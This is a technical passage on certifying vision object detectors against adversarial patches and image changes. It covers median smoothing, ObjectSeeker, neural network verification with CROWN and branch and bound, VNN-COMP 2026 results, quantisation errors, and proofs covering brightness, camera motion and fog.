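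The argument from accidents mainly supports testing ordinary clothes, bags and prints, because a chance pattern is very unlikely to be as effective as one found by deliberate search. The argument from scale better supports testing attacks themselves, and it becomes stronger the more readily patterns transfer between detectors. A sensible compromise is to cover ordinary patterns in the safety requirement and deliberate ones in a separate security requirement. The developer would test printed patterns at the required detection range and report the results separately from the ordinary miss rate.

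Passing such a test is evidence only about the patterns in it. Zheng and colleagues tested SAC, a defence that finds and removes patches, on a type of pattern absent from its training data, and average precision was 4%. After retraining on a more varied collection that still excluded this type, average precision rose to 71%. With another defence, Adyolo, the same retraining raised it only from 18% to 22%. Attackers who know the defence can also design patterns to get past it. PAD, a more complex defence, withstood these attacks better, but it took about 30 seconds per image and tended to mistake people for patches in the tests with printed patches.

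### Median smoothing

Some defences have certified robustness, a guarantee that covers every attack within stated limits. Chiang and colleagues developed the first such defence for object detectors, median smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the detector on all of them and takes the median of each output, such as the position of a box's left edge.

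Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and ε the size of the largest change the attacker may make. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. After any change smaller than ε, the median stays between these two percentiles of the outputs for the original image:

lower = Φ(−ε/σ), upper = Φ(ε/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If ε equals σ, the limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

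The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of the original image overlap with those of the altered image. Suppose that ε equals σ and that 84% of the original's noisy copies put the left edge at or below pixel 106. The attacker can reduce this share, but the share's position on the normal curve, Φ⁻¹(share), can fall by at most ε/σ, which is 1 here. Since Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, it can fall to 0 at worst, a share of 50%. At least half of the altered image's noisy copies therefore still put the edge at or below pixel 106, so their median does too. The same reasoning in the other direction gives the lower limit.

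The software then checks the worst combination of positions for the four edges. Suppose the median box exactly matches an annotator's box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. If each edge can move by up to 4 pixels, the lowest possible IoU is 0.74, so the detection is certified at the usual threshold of 0.5. If each edge can move by up to 9 pixels, the IoU can fall to 0.45 and the detection is not certified.

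Detectors complicate this method because the number and order of the boxes vary between noisy copies. Chiang and colleagues grouped the boxes by class and position and sorted them, so that they would usually take the median of boxes around the same object. They also removed most of the noise before running the detector. Without this step, average precision on unattacked images fell from 32% to 9%.

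The certified results are poor. On COCO's everyday photographs, with σ at 0.25 and ε at 0.36, smoothing reduced YOLOv3's average precision from 48.7% to 31.9% before any attack. The guaranteed average precision under attack was 4.2%. An actual attack reduced recall by only 1.1%, so the guarantee probably understates the detector's robustness, though a stronger attack might do more harm. The guarantee is statistical, unlike a proof computed from the network's weights, because Chiang and colleagues estimated each limit from 2,000 noisy copies, with 99.999% confidence.

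An ε of 0.36 is far too small to cover a printed patch. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker spreads the change evenly over a colour image 416 pixels square, each value changes by about an eighth of one 8-bit brightness step. If an A4 patch fills 23 by 33 pixels and changes each value there by 0.3, the change has an L2 norm of about 14, or 40 times the limit.

### Covering parts of the image

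Xiang and colleagues designed ObjectSeeker to defend detectors against adversarial patches. The software divides the image in two along each of a set of evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines. For each line, it covers one part at a time and runs the detector on the other. If a line misses the patch, covering the part that contains the patch removes it completely, whatever is printed on it. The detector can then find the person if enough of the person is still visible.

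The software combines the boxes from all these runs with those from the full image. It deletes a box from a half-covered image only if a single box from the full image already covers more than 60% of it. This stops an attacker from removing a good detection by adding false boxes elsewhere. To certify a person in a labeled test image, a program tries every allowed patch position and checks that a suitable box always remains. The guarantee is weak because, in the main results, the box only needs to have the right class and overlap the person slightly, so a box around the whole street would count.

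On the KITTI road scenes, ObjectSeeker barely changed ordinary average precision (92.9%, compared with 93.2% without it). The certified share of objects depended heavily on where the attacker could put a square patch covering 1% of the image:

| Patch position | ObjectSeeker | DetectorGuard (earlier method) |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 82.3% | 24.2% |
| Close to the object | 48.9% | 8.3% |
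| On the object | 10.3% | 0.7% |

The first row is relevant to a poster beside the road, and the last row to a pattern on clothing. These figures combine cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The figures for pedestrians alone are probably worse, because Xiang and colleagues found that smaller objects were harder to certify.

On the other hand, a patch covering 1% of the image can be larger than a distant person. In Feifel and colleagues' images, it would be about 145 pixels square, while a person 22 metres away covers only about 0.7% of the image. The attacker could hide most of that person behind the patch. An A4 sheet at the same distance covers about 0.04% of the image, so 10.3% is probably too pessimistic for a pattern of that size.

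A defence without a guarantee can do better against known patterns than one with a guarantee. When Zheng and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 with one patch, its average precision was 32% with no defence, 69% with ObjectSeeker and 87% with NutNet, which has no guarantee.

Both certified methods need far more computation than ordinary detection. ObjectSeeker normally uses 30 lines in each direction, which makes 120 half-covered images plus the original. Suppose a car's computer can run the detector 30 times a second, and a nano-drone can run its network 18 times a second, as with PULP-Dronet:

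| Method | Runs per image | Time in the car | Distance at 50 km/h | Time on the drone | Distance at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 2,000 | 67 s | 926 m | 111 s | 222 m |
| ObjectSeeker, 30 lines each way | 121 | 4.0 s | 56 m | 6.7 s | 13 m |
| ObjectSeeker, 10 lines each way | 41 | 1.4 s | 19 m | 2.3 s | 4.6 m |

Even the fastest option would use up most of a car's detection range and more than all of a drone's. More hardware would help because the runs are independent and can be done in parallel. Xiang and colleagues processed 25 images a second with 10 lines each way, but they needed smaller images and eight workstation graphics cards. They also suggest applying the method to only some frames, which would leave the others without a guarantee. Running the method only in the laboratory would not certify a car that runs the detector without it.

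Protecting against several patches is even harder, because the software has to cover combinations of halves. In a trial with two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, Xiang and colleagues certified only 5.1% of objects when the patches could be on the object. *CertMask* (2025) describes a more efficient set of masks that is still guaranteed to cover the whole patch, but leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work. A car would need to handle both, because a patch on a pedestrian grows in the image as the car approaches.

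## Proving that a detection survives small image changes

Median smoothing and ObjectSeeker need many runs of the detector for every image from the vehicle's camera. A verifier runs in advance. For each test image, it tries to prove that the detector finds the person in every image in the perturbation set, which usually allows each pixel value to change by at most ε. The vehicle runs the unmodified network at its normal speed, but the proof covers only the test images the engineer chose.

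### Bounding a network of three neurons

Suppose that a tiny network receives only two pixels. Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes in their brightness, each anywhere from −1 to 1. Two neurons combine the changes, and a third computes the confidence score:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

The max(0, …) step, which replaces negative values with zero, is called a ReLU and is very common in neural networks. The detector reports a person if the score is above 0, and the unchanged image scores 2.5. The verifier has to show that the score stays above 0 for every allowed pair of changes.

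Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, one layer at a time. Here x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2, as does h₂. The lower bound on the score is then 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, and the proof fails. The method is fast, but its bounds are too loose. The two neurons can't both reach 2 on the same image, because h₁ reaches 2 only if both pixels get brighter and h₂ only if x₂ gets darker.

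Linear bounds keep track of this connection. When z lies between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is never above the straight line (z + 2)/2. Using this line for both neurons gives:

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, and the lower bound on the score rises to −0.5, which is still too low to prove that the detection survives. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, also needs a line below each ReLU in deeper networks. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, and an extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to tighten the bound.

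### Branch and bound

A negative bound may be a false alarm. *Order Leading Exploration* methods and most other modern verifiers therefore build on a procedure called branch and bound, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains on a small network. The verifier first runs the input that gave the negative bound through the real network. In the example above, the bound of −0.5 occurs at x₁ = 1, but the real score there is 0.5 whatever x₂ is, so this input is not a counterexample. The verifier then splits the problem in two, according to whether the input to one of the ReLUs is positive or negative. Within each half, that ReLU is a straight line, so it no longer needs to be approximated.

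| Case | Highest h₁ + h₂ | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 (h₁ is zero) | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 3 | −0.5, so split again |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 (h₂ is zero) | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 (the sum is 2x₁) | 0.5 |

The first, third and fourth cases cover every possible input, and the score is at least 0.5 in each, so the detection is robust.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods and processes many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. The β stands for extra variables that incorporate each split's condition, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, into the linear bounds.

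Each split can double the number of cases. A ReLU needs a split only if its input can change sign within the perturbation set. With n such ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ cases, which is 4 for the example, about a billion for 30 ReLUs and 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. A larger ε lets more inputs change sign, so a proof that takes seconds at one ε may be infeasible at twice that value.

A method that is fast for every network is unlikely to exist. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that turns logic puzzles into small ReLU networks. A verifier that was fast on all networks would solve all such puzzles quickly, which no known program can do. But many useful networks are much easier to verify than the worst case. Another benchmark uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and five inputs. Early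 verifiers took from seconds to days per property and did not finish some properties. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

### Many boxes for one person

For a classifier, the verifier only has to show that the right class always scores higher than every other class. The cut-down YOLO network in the competition outputs 845 boxes with 25 numbers each, and the best box may differ between images in the perturbation set. A proof about one fixed box can therefore fail even though every image has some box that detects the person.

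Non-maximum suppression causes the opposite problem, because it can delete a box that the verifier has proved correct. Suppose a person is 40 pixels wide, and boxes A and B are the same size as the person but shifted 10 and 20 pixels to the right. Their IoUs with the person are 0.6 and 0.33, so only A counts as a detection. The verifier proves that A's score stays between 0.6 and 0.8 and B's between 0.5 and 0.7, so B might score higher than A on some image in the set. Because A and B have an IoU of 0.6, non-maximum suppression with a limit of 0.5 would then keep B and delete A, and the person would count as missed. To rule this out, the verifier can calculate a bound on A's score minus B's. This is often tighter than comparing the two separate ranges, because both scores depend on the same pixels.

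*Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) deals with this by changing the detector to enlarge its boxes and use non-max-inclusion instead of non-maximum suppression. At least one remaining box is then guaranteed to contain the whole object, a guarantee that ordinary non-maximum suppression would lose. Enlarging the boxes is reasonable for braking, but it makes the object seem closer or wider than it is.

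### Bounding the overlap

The verifier also has to show that the box stays in the right place. Take the example from median smoothing again, in which the predicted box matches the person's true box of 40 by 100 pixels and each edge may move by up to 4 pixels. The smallest possible intersection is 32 × 92 = 2,944 square pixels. The largest possible predicted box is 48 × 108 = 5,184. Calculating the limits of the intersection and the union separately gives a largest union of 4,000 + 5,184 − 2,944 = 6,240, and so:

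lowest IoU = 2,944 / 6,240 = 0.47

This fails the usual threshold of 0.5. But the calculation combines the intersection of a shrunken box with the area of an enlarged one, and no single box can be both. If all four edges move inwards, the predicted box lies inside the true one and the union is just the true box:

lowest IoU = 2,944 / 4,000 = 0.74

This is the true minimum, and the detection passes easily. Moving an edge away from its true position lowers the IoU wherever the other edges are, so the worst box must have every edge at one end of its range. Four edges with two ends each give 16 boxes, and the program can check them all, as Chiang and colleagues did for median smoothing. For this person, the exact method can certify movements of up to 8 pixels per edge, compared with 3 when the limits are separate.

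Someone twice as far away has a box of 20 by 50 pixels. A movement of 4 pixels per edge then lowers the IoU to 0.504, so the bounds on edge movement must be much tighter for distant people.

### Proofs for runway detectors

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, tested both ways of bounding the IoU on a network that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. They used 40 simulated images of an airport in Reykjavík in clear weather, each 256 by 256 pixels, taken from 0.6 to 2 kilometres away. CROWN calculated how far each edge of the box could move under random-looking noise, and the second step calculated the lowest IoU. These are the shares of boxes that they could certify at an IoU of 0.5:

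| Noise limit ε | Separate limits on intersection and union | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |

At ε = 0.0004, the exact method certified nearly four times as many boxes with the same network and the same bounds on its edges, and took negligible extra computing time. How the network was bounded mattered just as much. Cohen and colleagues could not certify any boxes with interval bounds alone, but the exact method certified 8.3% at the lowest noise limit when they used a mixture of interval and linear bounds.

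However, these noise limits are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step of an 8-bit image is 0.0039, almost five times the largest ε in the table. In that case, the proof covers no 8-bit image other than the original. Cohen and colleagues also tested uniform changes in brightness and contrast. They call their network a toy model.

The task is also simpler than finding pedestrians. Each image has one runway and the network outputs one box, so it doesn't need non-maximum suppression. The network also outputs no confidence score, so the proof concerns only where the box is, whereas a pedestrian detector can also fail by giving no box.

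### Attempts on larger detectors

Later work has certified detectors that are more like ordinary ones. *LipSSD* describes a 2025 study in which Nirala and Sarkar trained and certified a modified YOLOv2 runway detector, using interval bounds on image crops of 128 by 128 pixels.

Even compact detectors can be too hard to verify. *ROSAR* (Aubard, Antal and colleagues, 2024) examines a small YOLOX detector that finds walls in sonar images from an underwater vehicle. The team lacked the computing power for a proof with α,β-CROWN, so they used only its counterexample search. If the search found none within two minutes, they treated the property as satisfied. They repeated the search at different noise levels to estimate where the detector starts to fail. This is a useful test, but the detector may start to fail at less noise than estimated, because a longer or better search might find counterexamples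 that this one missed.

*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) verifies YOLO networks of practical size, including non-maximum suppression, by using a weaker guarantee that holds with a stated probability. The method first estimates the range of each network output under random image changes drawn from a stated distribution. It then tries to prove that non-maximum suppression can't remove the object for any outputs within those ranges. If the proof fails, it refines the ranges and tries again. Unlike a guarantee from median smoothing, this one applies to the detector itself.

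A guarantee about random noise is much weaker than one about the worst case. Suppose a neuron adds up the 8,112 values of a 52-by-52 colour image with weights of equal size, and each value moves one step up or down. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by about √8,112, or 90 steps. An attacker who chooses every direction can move it by 8,112. Liu and colleagues' guarantee is therefore relevant to camera noise but gives little protection against an attacker.

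### Results of the 2026 competition

The strongest worst-case results for a multi-box detector come from VNN-COMP 2026, in which 13 verifiers took part. Its YOLO benchmark has the same cut-down network and robustness property as in 2025. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, had these results on five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Network and input | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
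|---|---|---|---|---|
| yolo | Cut-down YOLOv2, 52-by-52 colour image | 66 of 72 | 0 | 6 |
| cctsdb_yolo | About 100,000 weights, 2 variable inputs | 11 of 39 | 28 | 0 |
| collins_aerospace | 1.8 million weights, 1.2 million inputs | 0 of 6 | 6 | 0 |
| traffic_signs_recognition | Binarised classifiers, 0.9–1.8 million weights | 0 of 45 | 36 | 9 |
| vggnet16 | Image classifier, 138 million weights | 18 of 18 | 0 | 0 |

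The YOLO result is good evidence that branch and bound works on a network with many boxes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that uses linear bounds without splitting, proved only 8 of the 72 cases. The time limit averaged five minutes per case on a powerful graphics card, which is reasonable for verification before deployment.

The result does not carry over directly to a car. The benchmark uses a network trained to resist attacks, and the property leaves out non-maximum suppression and false boxes. The benchmark description doesn't give the size of the image changes, so a reader can't tell whether the proofs cover several brightness steps or a fraction of one.

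The aerospace benchmark is closer in size to a real camera system, with 1.2 million inputs, about as many as the values in a 640-by-640 colour image. Four verifiers found counterexamples in all six cases, and no verifier produced a proof. To find a counterexample, a program only has to run the network on promising inputs, which is feasible even for large networks. An engineer therefore can't tell from these six failures whether a proof would be possible for a more robust network of this size. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of this benchmark or cctsdb_yolo, so it is unclear how serious the failures are.

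### Training a network to be provable

Ordinary training produces networks that are accurate but hard to verify. Certified training uses the verifier's bounds to compute the worst possible outputs for each training image, then adjusts the weights to make even those outputs correct.

In the example with three neurons, training could halve the weights on h₁ and h₂. Interval bounds would then give a lowest score of 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5, so even the simplest method would give a proof. But the score would also respond only half as much to the image's content, making it harder to tell a person from the background. This is why certified training usually reduces accuracy.

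Although tighter bounds give better proofs, *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that looser interval bounds work better in training. This is because the error they produce changes more smoothly as the weights change, which makes it easier to reduce.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six certified classifiers, each tested on 10,000 small pictures. The limit ε is in 8-bit brightness steps, and α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per picture:

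| Pictures | ε | Network | Correct on unaltered pictures | Proved correct | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

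CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and 32-by-32-pixel pictures, yet with a guarantee against changes of 8 steps, the standard network classified just 57% of unaltered pictures correctly. The adversarially trained networks of Madry and colleagues classified 79 to 87% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, though without any proof. A pedestrian detector that lost this much accuracy would miss far more people on ordinary images than the guarantee could save. At 2 steps the network loses less accuracy, but changes that small are about the size of faint camera noise.

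Another approach is to limit how strongly each layer can respond to a change. If no layer increases the size of a change, neither does the whole network, which then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. *LipSSD* applies this to two types of detector. For one of them, FCOS, it lowered average precision on unaltered KITTI road scenes from 78.7% to 74.7%, but raised it from 35.1% to 69.0% under an attack on object classification. The attack could change each image by a total of at most 1, measured in the same way as for median smoothing.

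These figures come from attacks, so they don't certify robustness. The developers did not constrain the final layer that places the boxes, and limiting how much the outputs change does not by itself guarantee that non-maximum suppression will keep the same boxes. Still, the loss of 4 points is much smaller than the losses in the table, so this may be a more practical way to make a detector robust when a formal proof isn't required.

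### Whether small networks are easier to prove

Fewer neurons mean fewer possible splits, and the CIFAR-10 results at 2 steps fit this. The wide network had more than twice as many undecided pictures as the standard one. The wide network may still be more robust, since up to 74.6% of its pictures could be robust, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. But a developer who needs a proof would choose the standard network, because 66.0% of its pictures were proven robust, compared with 60.3% for the wide one.

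But the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 has 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its cases, some of which changed only a few pixels. By the layer sizes that Cohen and colleagues list, their runway network has about 17 million weights, nearly all in one layer. Aubard and colleagues could not verify a detector designed for small computers. The number of ReLUs whose inputs can change sign within the perturbation set matters more, and it depends on the training, the number of pixels that can change, and ε. Pruning a detector may therefore help, but it does not replace training the detector to be provable.

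Binarised networks are an extreme form of compression that restricts the weights, the values passed between layers, or both to −1 and 1. They need very little memory, which makes them attractive for small drones. In the competition, three such networks classified German traffic signs, and the two best classified more than 95% of ordinary test images correctly. The benchmark used three pictures per network and five noise limits from 1 to 15. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 cases, and no verifier proved robustness in any of the other nine.

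Part of the reason is that binarising a value creates a sudden jump. Suppose that a neuron's sum lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A ReLU turns this into a value between 0 and 0.1, but binarising turns it into −1 or 1. A tiny uncertainty becomes the largest possible one, and the next layer receives it from many neurons. The benchmark shows that a network can be small enough for a drone and still be too hard for the competition's verifiers to analyse. It doesn't show that binarising made these networks less robust, because it has no full-precision versions for comparison, and a limit of 15 steps would be hard for most classifiers.

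### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program and may itself contain errors. Ladner and colleagues list the number of wrong answers, including missing counterexamples, that each verifier gave on the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. α,β-CROWN gave 1, nnenum 58 and NeuralSAT 94. Agate gave 955, which its developer attributes to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The published totals combine missing counterexamples, which waste time, with false proofs, which could put an unsafe detector on the road.

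Vibecheck, which came second overall, had no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It proved 64 of the 72 YOLO cases, so it and α,β-CROWN must both have proved at least 58 of the same cases. A proof by two separately written verifiers is stronger evidence than a proof by one, although a mistake in how the engineer stated the property could affect both.

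The competition can miss false proofs, because a false proof is exposed only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of image classifiers called vision transformers, the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's result could be a real advance, but ACT gave 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks, so someone should check the result independently.

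"Proved" also means different things for different tools. SobolBox bases its answers on sampling, and its developer describes them as high-confidence but unsound. NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An engineer who puts a verifier's result in a safety case should state which method produced it.

Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Because of rounding, the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions, so the same network can give slightly different scores on two computers. If a proof shows only that a score stays above the threshold by a millionth, the real detector's score could still fall below it.

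Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the limits slightly, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could score as correct. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the input limits and checked it on one fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier still got its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software used for the check.

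A verifier can avoid the problem in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say it is sound in this respect on ordinary processors. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. Until then, an engineer can require a margin well above the rounding error.

### The network on the chip

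The deployed network often differs from the verified one by much more than floating-point error. Verifiers usually analyse the trained 32-bit network, but a nano-drone's GAP8 chip runs an integer version, usually 8-bit. The only benchmarks with low-precision arithmetic that Ladner and colleagues describe are the binarised classifiers.

The network with three neurons shows how a proof may no longer hold after quantisation. In exact arithmetic, the network's score is never below 0.5. Suppose the chip stores h₁ and h₂, which range from 0 to 2, with only 2 bits each, so the available values are 0, 0.67, 1.33 and 2. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons have the value 1, halfway between 0.67 and 1.33. A chip that rounds halves up stores 1.33 for each and computes a score of 2.5 − 1.33 − 1.33 = −0.17. It then misses the person, although the proof is correct for the original network.

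With more bits, the engineer can rescue the proof by subtracting the largest possible rounding error:

| Bits per value | Largest error in the score | Guaranteed score on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.49 |

In a deep network, rounding errors from early layers pass through the later ones and may grow, so the total error can exceed the margin even at 8 bits. The verifier can allow for this by including each rounding in the bounds as an unknown error of up to half a quantization step, but this makes the bounds looser and the proof harder.

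Clipping can cause errors much larger than half a step, so it needs separate treatment. For example, a proof about the 32-bit version of Jafari and colleagues' person detector would not have shown that the 8-bit conversion clipped the boxes of the nearest people. The engineer therefore has to either verify the converted network, with its actual ranges and rounding rules, or prove a limit on how far its outputs can differ from those of the original.

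One advantage of whole-number arithmetic is that a verifier can reproduce the chip's calculations exactly, because the order of addition doesn't affect the sum unless a total overflows.

Some nano-drone networks may also be easier to verify than a car's detector. PULP-Frontnet, which a drone uses to follow a person, takes 15,360 pixel values, less than twice as many as the YOLO benchmark, and has only four outputs. It needs no non-maximum suppression or IoU, so an engineer could try to prove directly that small pixel changes never move the estimated position by more than, say, 10 centimetres. The proof would limit only the effect of those changes, so an estimate that was already 80 centimetres wrong on the original image could stay wrong on every image in the set.

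## Proving robustness to realistic changes and for the whole vehicle

A verifier can't prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, because no formula defines which images contain one. Each pixel proof instead covers small changes to one labeled image, so it gives little information about how the detector handles rain, dusk or a person who turns to face the car.

Allowing larger pixel changes does not help. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, a person's coat has the value 0.6 and the road behind it has the value 0.4. If every pixel can change by up to 0.1, the set of allowed images includes one in which coat and road are both 0.5 and the person has vanished, so no detector could pass the test. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) similarly point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a set large enough to contain the night version of a daytime image also contains images that no camera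 could take.

The main solution is to describe a realistic change by a few numbers, called parameters, and prove the property for every value in a range. A parameter might set the brightness, blur width or camera angle.

### Brightness as a single parameter

The simplest model of a brightness change adds the same amount b to every pixel:

new value = original value + b, for every b from −β to β

The network with three neurons shows why this makes a proof easier. Its score is 2.5 − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the changes in its two pixels. If only the brightness changes, x₁ and x₂ both equal the brightness change b. Then x₁ − x₂ is 0, and x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2 when b lies between −1 and 1. The score is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 0 = 0.5. Interval bounds, which failed when the pixels could change separately, now give a proof without splitting.

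The verification problem must encode that a brightness change b shifts all pixels together. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, did this by adding a layer in front of the network that takes b as an input and adds it to every pixel. Their network, an Airbus prototype, sorts greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, and the verifier Marabou finished its noise and brightness analysis for 1,097 of those.

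Marabou proved 1,073 images robust to brightness changes of up to 0.1, and 958 robust to changes of up to 0.5, half the full range. When the contrast could fall or rise by half, it proved 839 of the 1,145 images robust. When each pixel could change separately by up to 0.1, it proved only 14 robust and found counterexamples for 829.

These proofs assume that brightness changes by the same amount across the whole image. At dusk, a pale face loses more brightness than a dark coat, headlights brighten part of the scene, and the camera produces more noise. When Elboher and colleagues combined brightness changes of up to 0.1 with separate pixel changes of up to 0.05, the number of proofs fell from 1,073 to 194. The network also had an easier task than a detector because each image was already centred on one object. The published totals combine all four classes, so the proof rate for people could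 be lower.

More parameters make the model more realistic but the proof harder. Verifiers often divide each parameter's range into pieces to get tighter bounds. With ten pieces per parameter, a proof for brightness alone takes 10 calculations, while a proof for all six parameters of camera position and rotation takes a million.

### Changes that a network generates

To simulate snow or heavy rain, an engineer can train a second network, a generator, to alter images. The generator takes the original image and a few numbers that control the alteration. The verifier then treats the generator and the classifier as one long network and checks every setting of those numbers within a chosen range.

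Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that uses a generator network to slant handwritten digits. The benchmark covers a range of slant around an average calculated by another network. A simple formula could also slant a digit, so the benchmark tests the method but doesn't show that it would work for snow.

If the generator never draws a snowflake in front of a face, the proof doesn't cover that case. If it sometimes distorts a person beyond recognition, the proof may fail because of an image that would never occur. An engineer could check for the first problem by measuring how closely the generator can reproduce real snow photographs that were not in the training data. The generator's neurons also increase the computation needed for verification.

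### A moving camera

When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift more in the image than distant ones, so predicting the new image requires knowing the distance to everything in view. MetaRoom, another benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, gets these distances from dense 3D scans of rooms. Its networks sort images of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 object classes. The camera can move by about 0.01 mm along one axis or turn by about 0.00025 degrees.

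These ranges are far too small for a vehicle. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.01 mm in less than a millionth of a second. The shaking drone's half-degree turn during one exposure is 2,000 times the benchmark's limit. MetaRoom also gives the verifier a separate range for each pixel, which discards the fact that all the pixels move together. This probably makes the proofs harder than necessary.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, keep that information by assuming that the scene is flat, like a road sign or a runway. One formula then gives where in the original image each new pixel comes from. Their program calculates a pixel's brightness at several camera positions and fits straight lines above and below those values. It then works out how fast the brightness could change between those positions and moves the lines apart until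 the brightness must lie between them at every position. The verifier receives these lines as functions of the camera's movement.

The method handles much larger movements, but few networks passed. For a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible, Durand and colleagues could certify 16% of test images when the camera moved by up to 10 cm and 1% when it turned by up to 1 degree. Nobody had trained this classifier to be robust, so better training might raise these figures. For networks that classify traffic signs, they certified no images with shifts of up to 1 metre or turns of up to 5 degrees, although the verifier ran out of time in 178 cases. For handwritten digits, the share they certified fell from 76% for sideways turns of up to 1 degree to 25% for up to 5 degrees and none for up to 10.

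The formula is wrong for people when the camera changes position, because a pedestrian isn't flat and stands in front of a background. But it holds for scenes of any shape when the camera only turns around its own centre, so an engineer could use this method to study how a drone's tilting and shaking affect its view of a person.

One difficulty is that a turning camera brings new scenery in at the edge of the image, and the program has to fill in those pixels without knowing what is there. On small pictures of animals and vehicles, with turns of up to 2.5 degrees, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of images when they filled the gap with black and 42% when they repeated part of the image instead. The method also does not cover a person's movements, such as walking or bending down.

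### From clear weather to fog

Ghalan and colleagues studied small networks that steer a car directly from camera images. In the CARLA simulator, they recorded the same views in clear weather and in fog, at night and with a low sun. They then blended each pair of images:

image(s) = clear image + s × (bad-condition image − clear image), for every s from 0 to 1

For each place along the road, the verifier CROWN calculated bounds on how far the blend could move the steering from its value on the clear image. Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of s into 16 pieces to tighten these bounds. Checking one condition took a few minutes on a graphics processor. Testing every combination of ten strengths across the 133 places on their urban road would require 10¹³³ tests.

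The limit on steering error came from the car's spare room in its lane, which was 67 cm on each side. At a constant 32 km/h, a steering error of 0.84 degrees lasting 1.85 seconds uses up all of that room. A network passed if no combination of strengths could push its average steering error along the route above 0.84 degrees.

On a simulated highway, the verifier's results matched the test drives in all six cases with bad conditions. However, Ghalan and colleagues chose the 1.85 seconds based on when cars left their lane on that highway, so the urban road is a fairer test. There, four of six cases matched. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the proof failed because it also covers fog or darkness that varies in strength from place to place. Only one network passed in a bad condition on this road. The condition was low sun, and the car used up the whole 67 cm in the test drive.

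Testing fog and low sun at full strength alone would have missed failures in the network that Ghalan and colleagues trained only on clear images of the urban road. Its average steering error was 69% of the limit in full fog but 101% at a strength of 0.41. For low sun, the error was 37% of the limit at full strength and 187% at a strength of 0.60.

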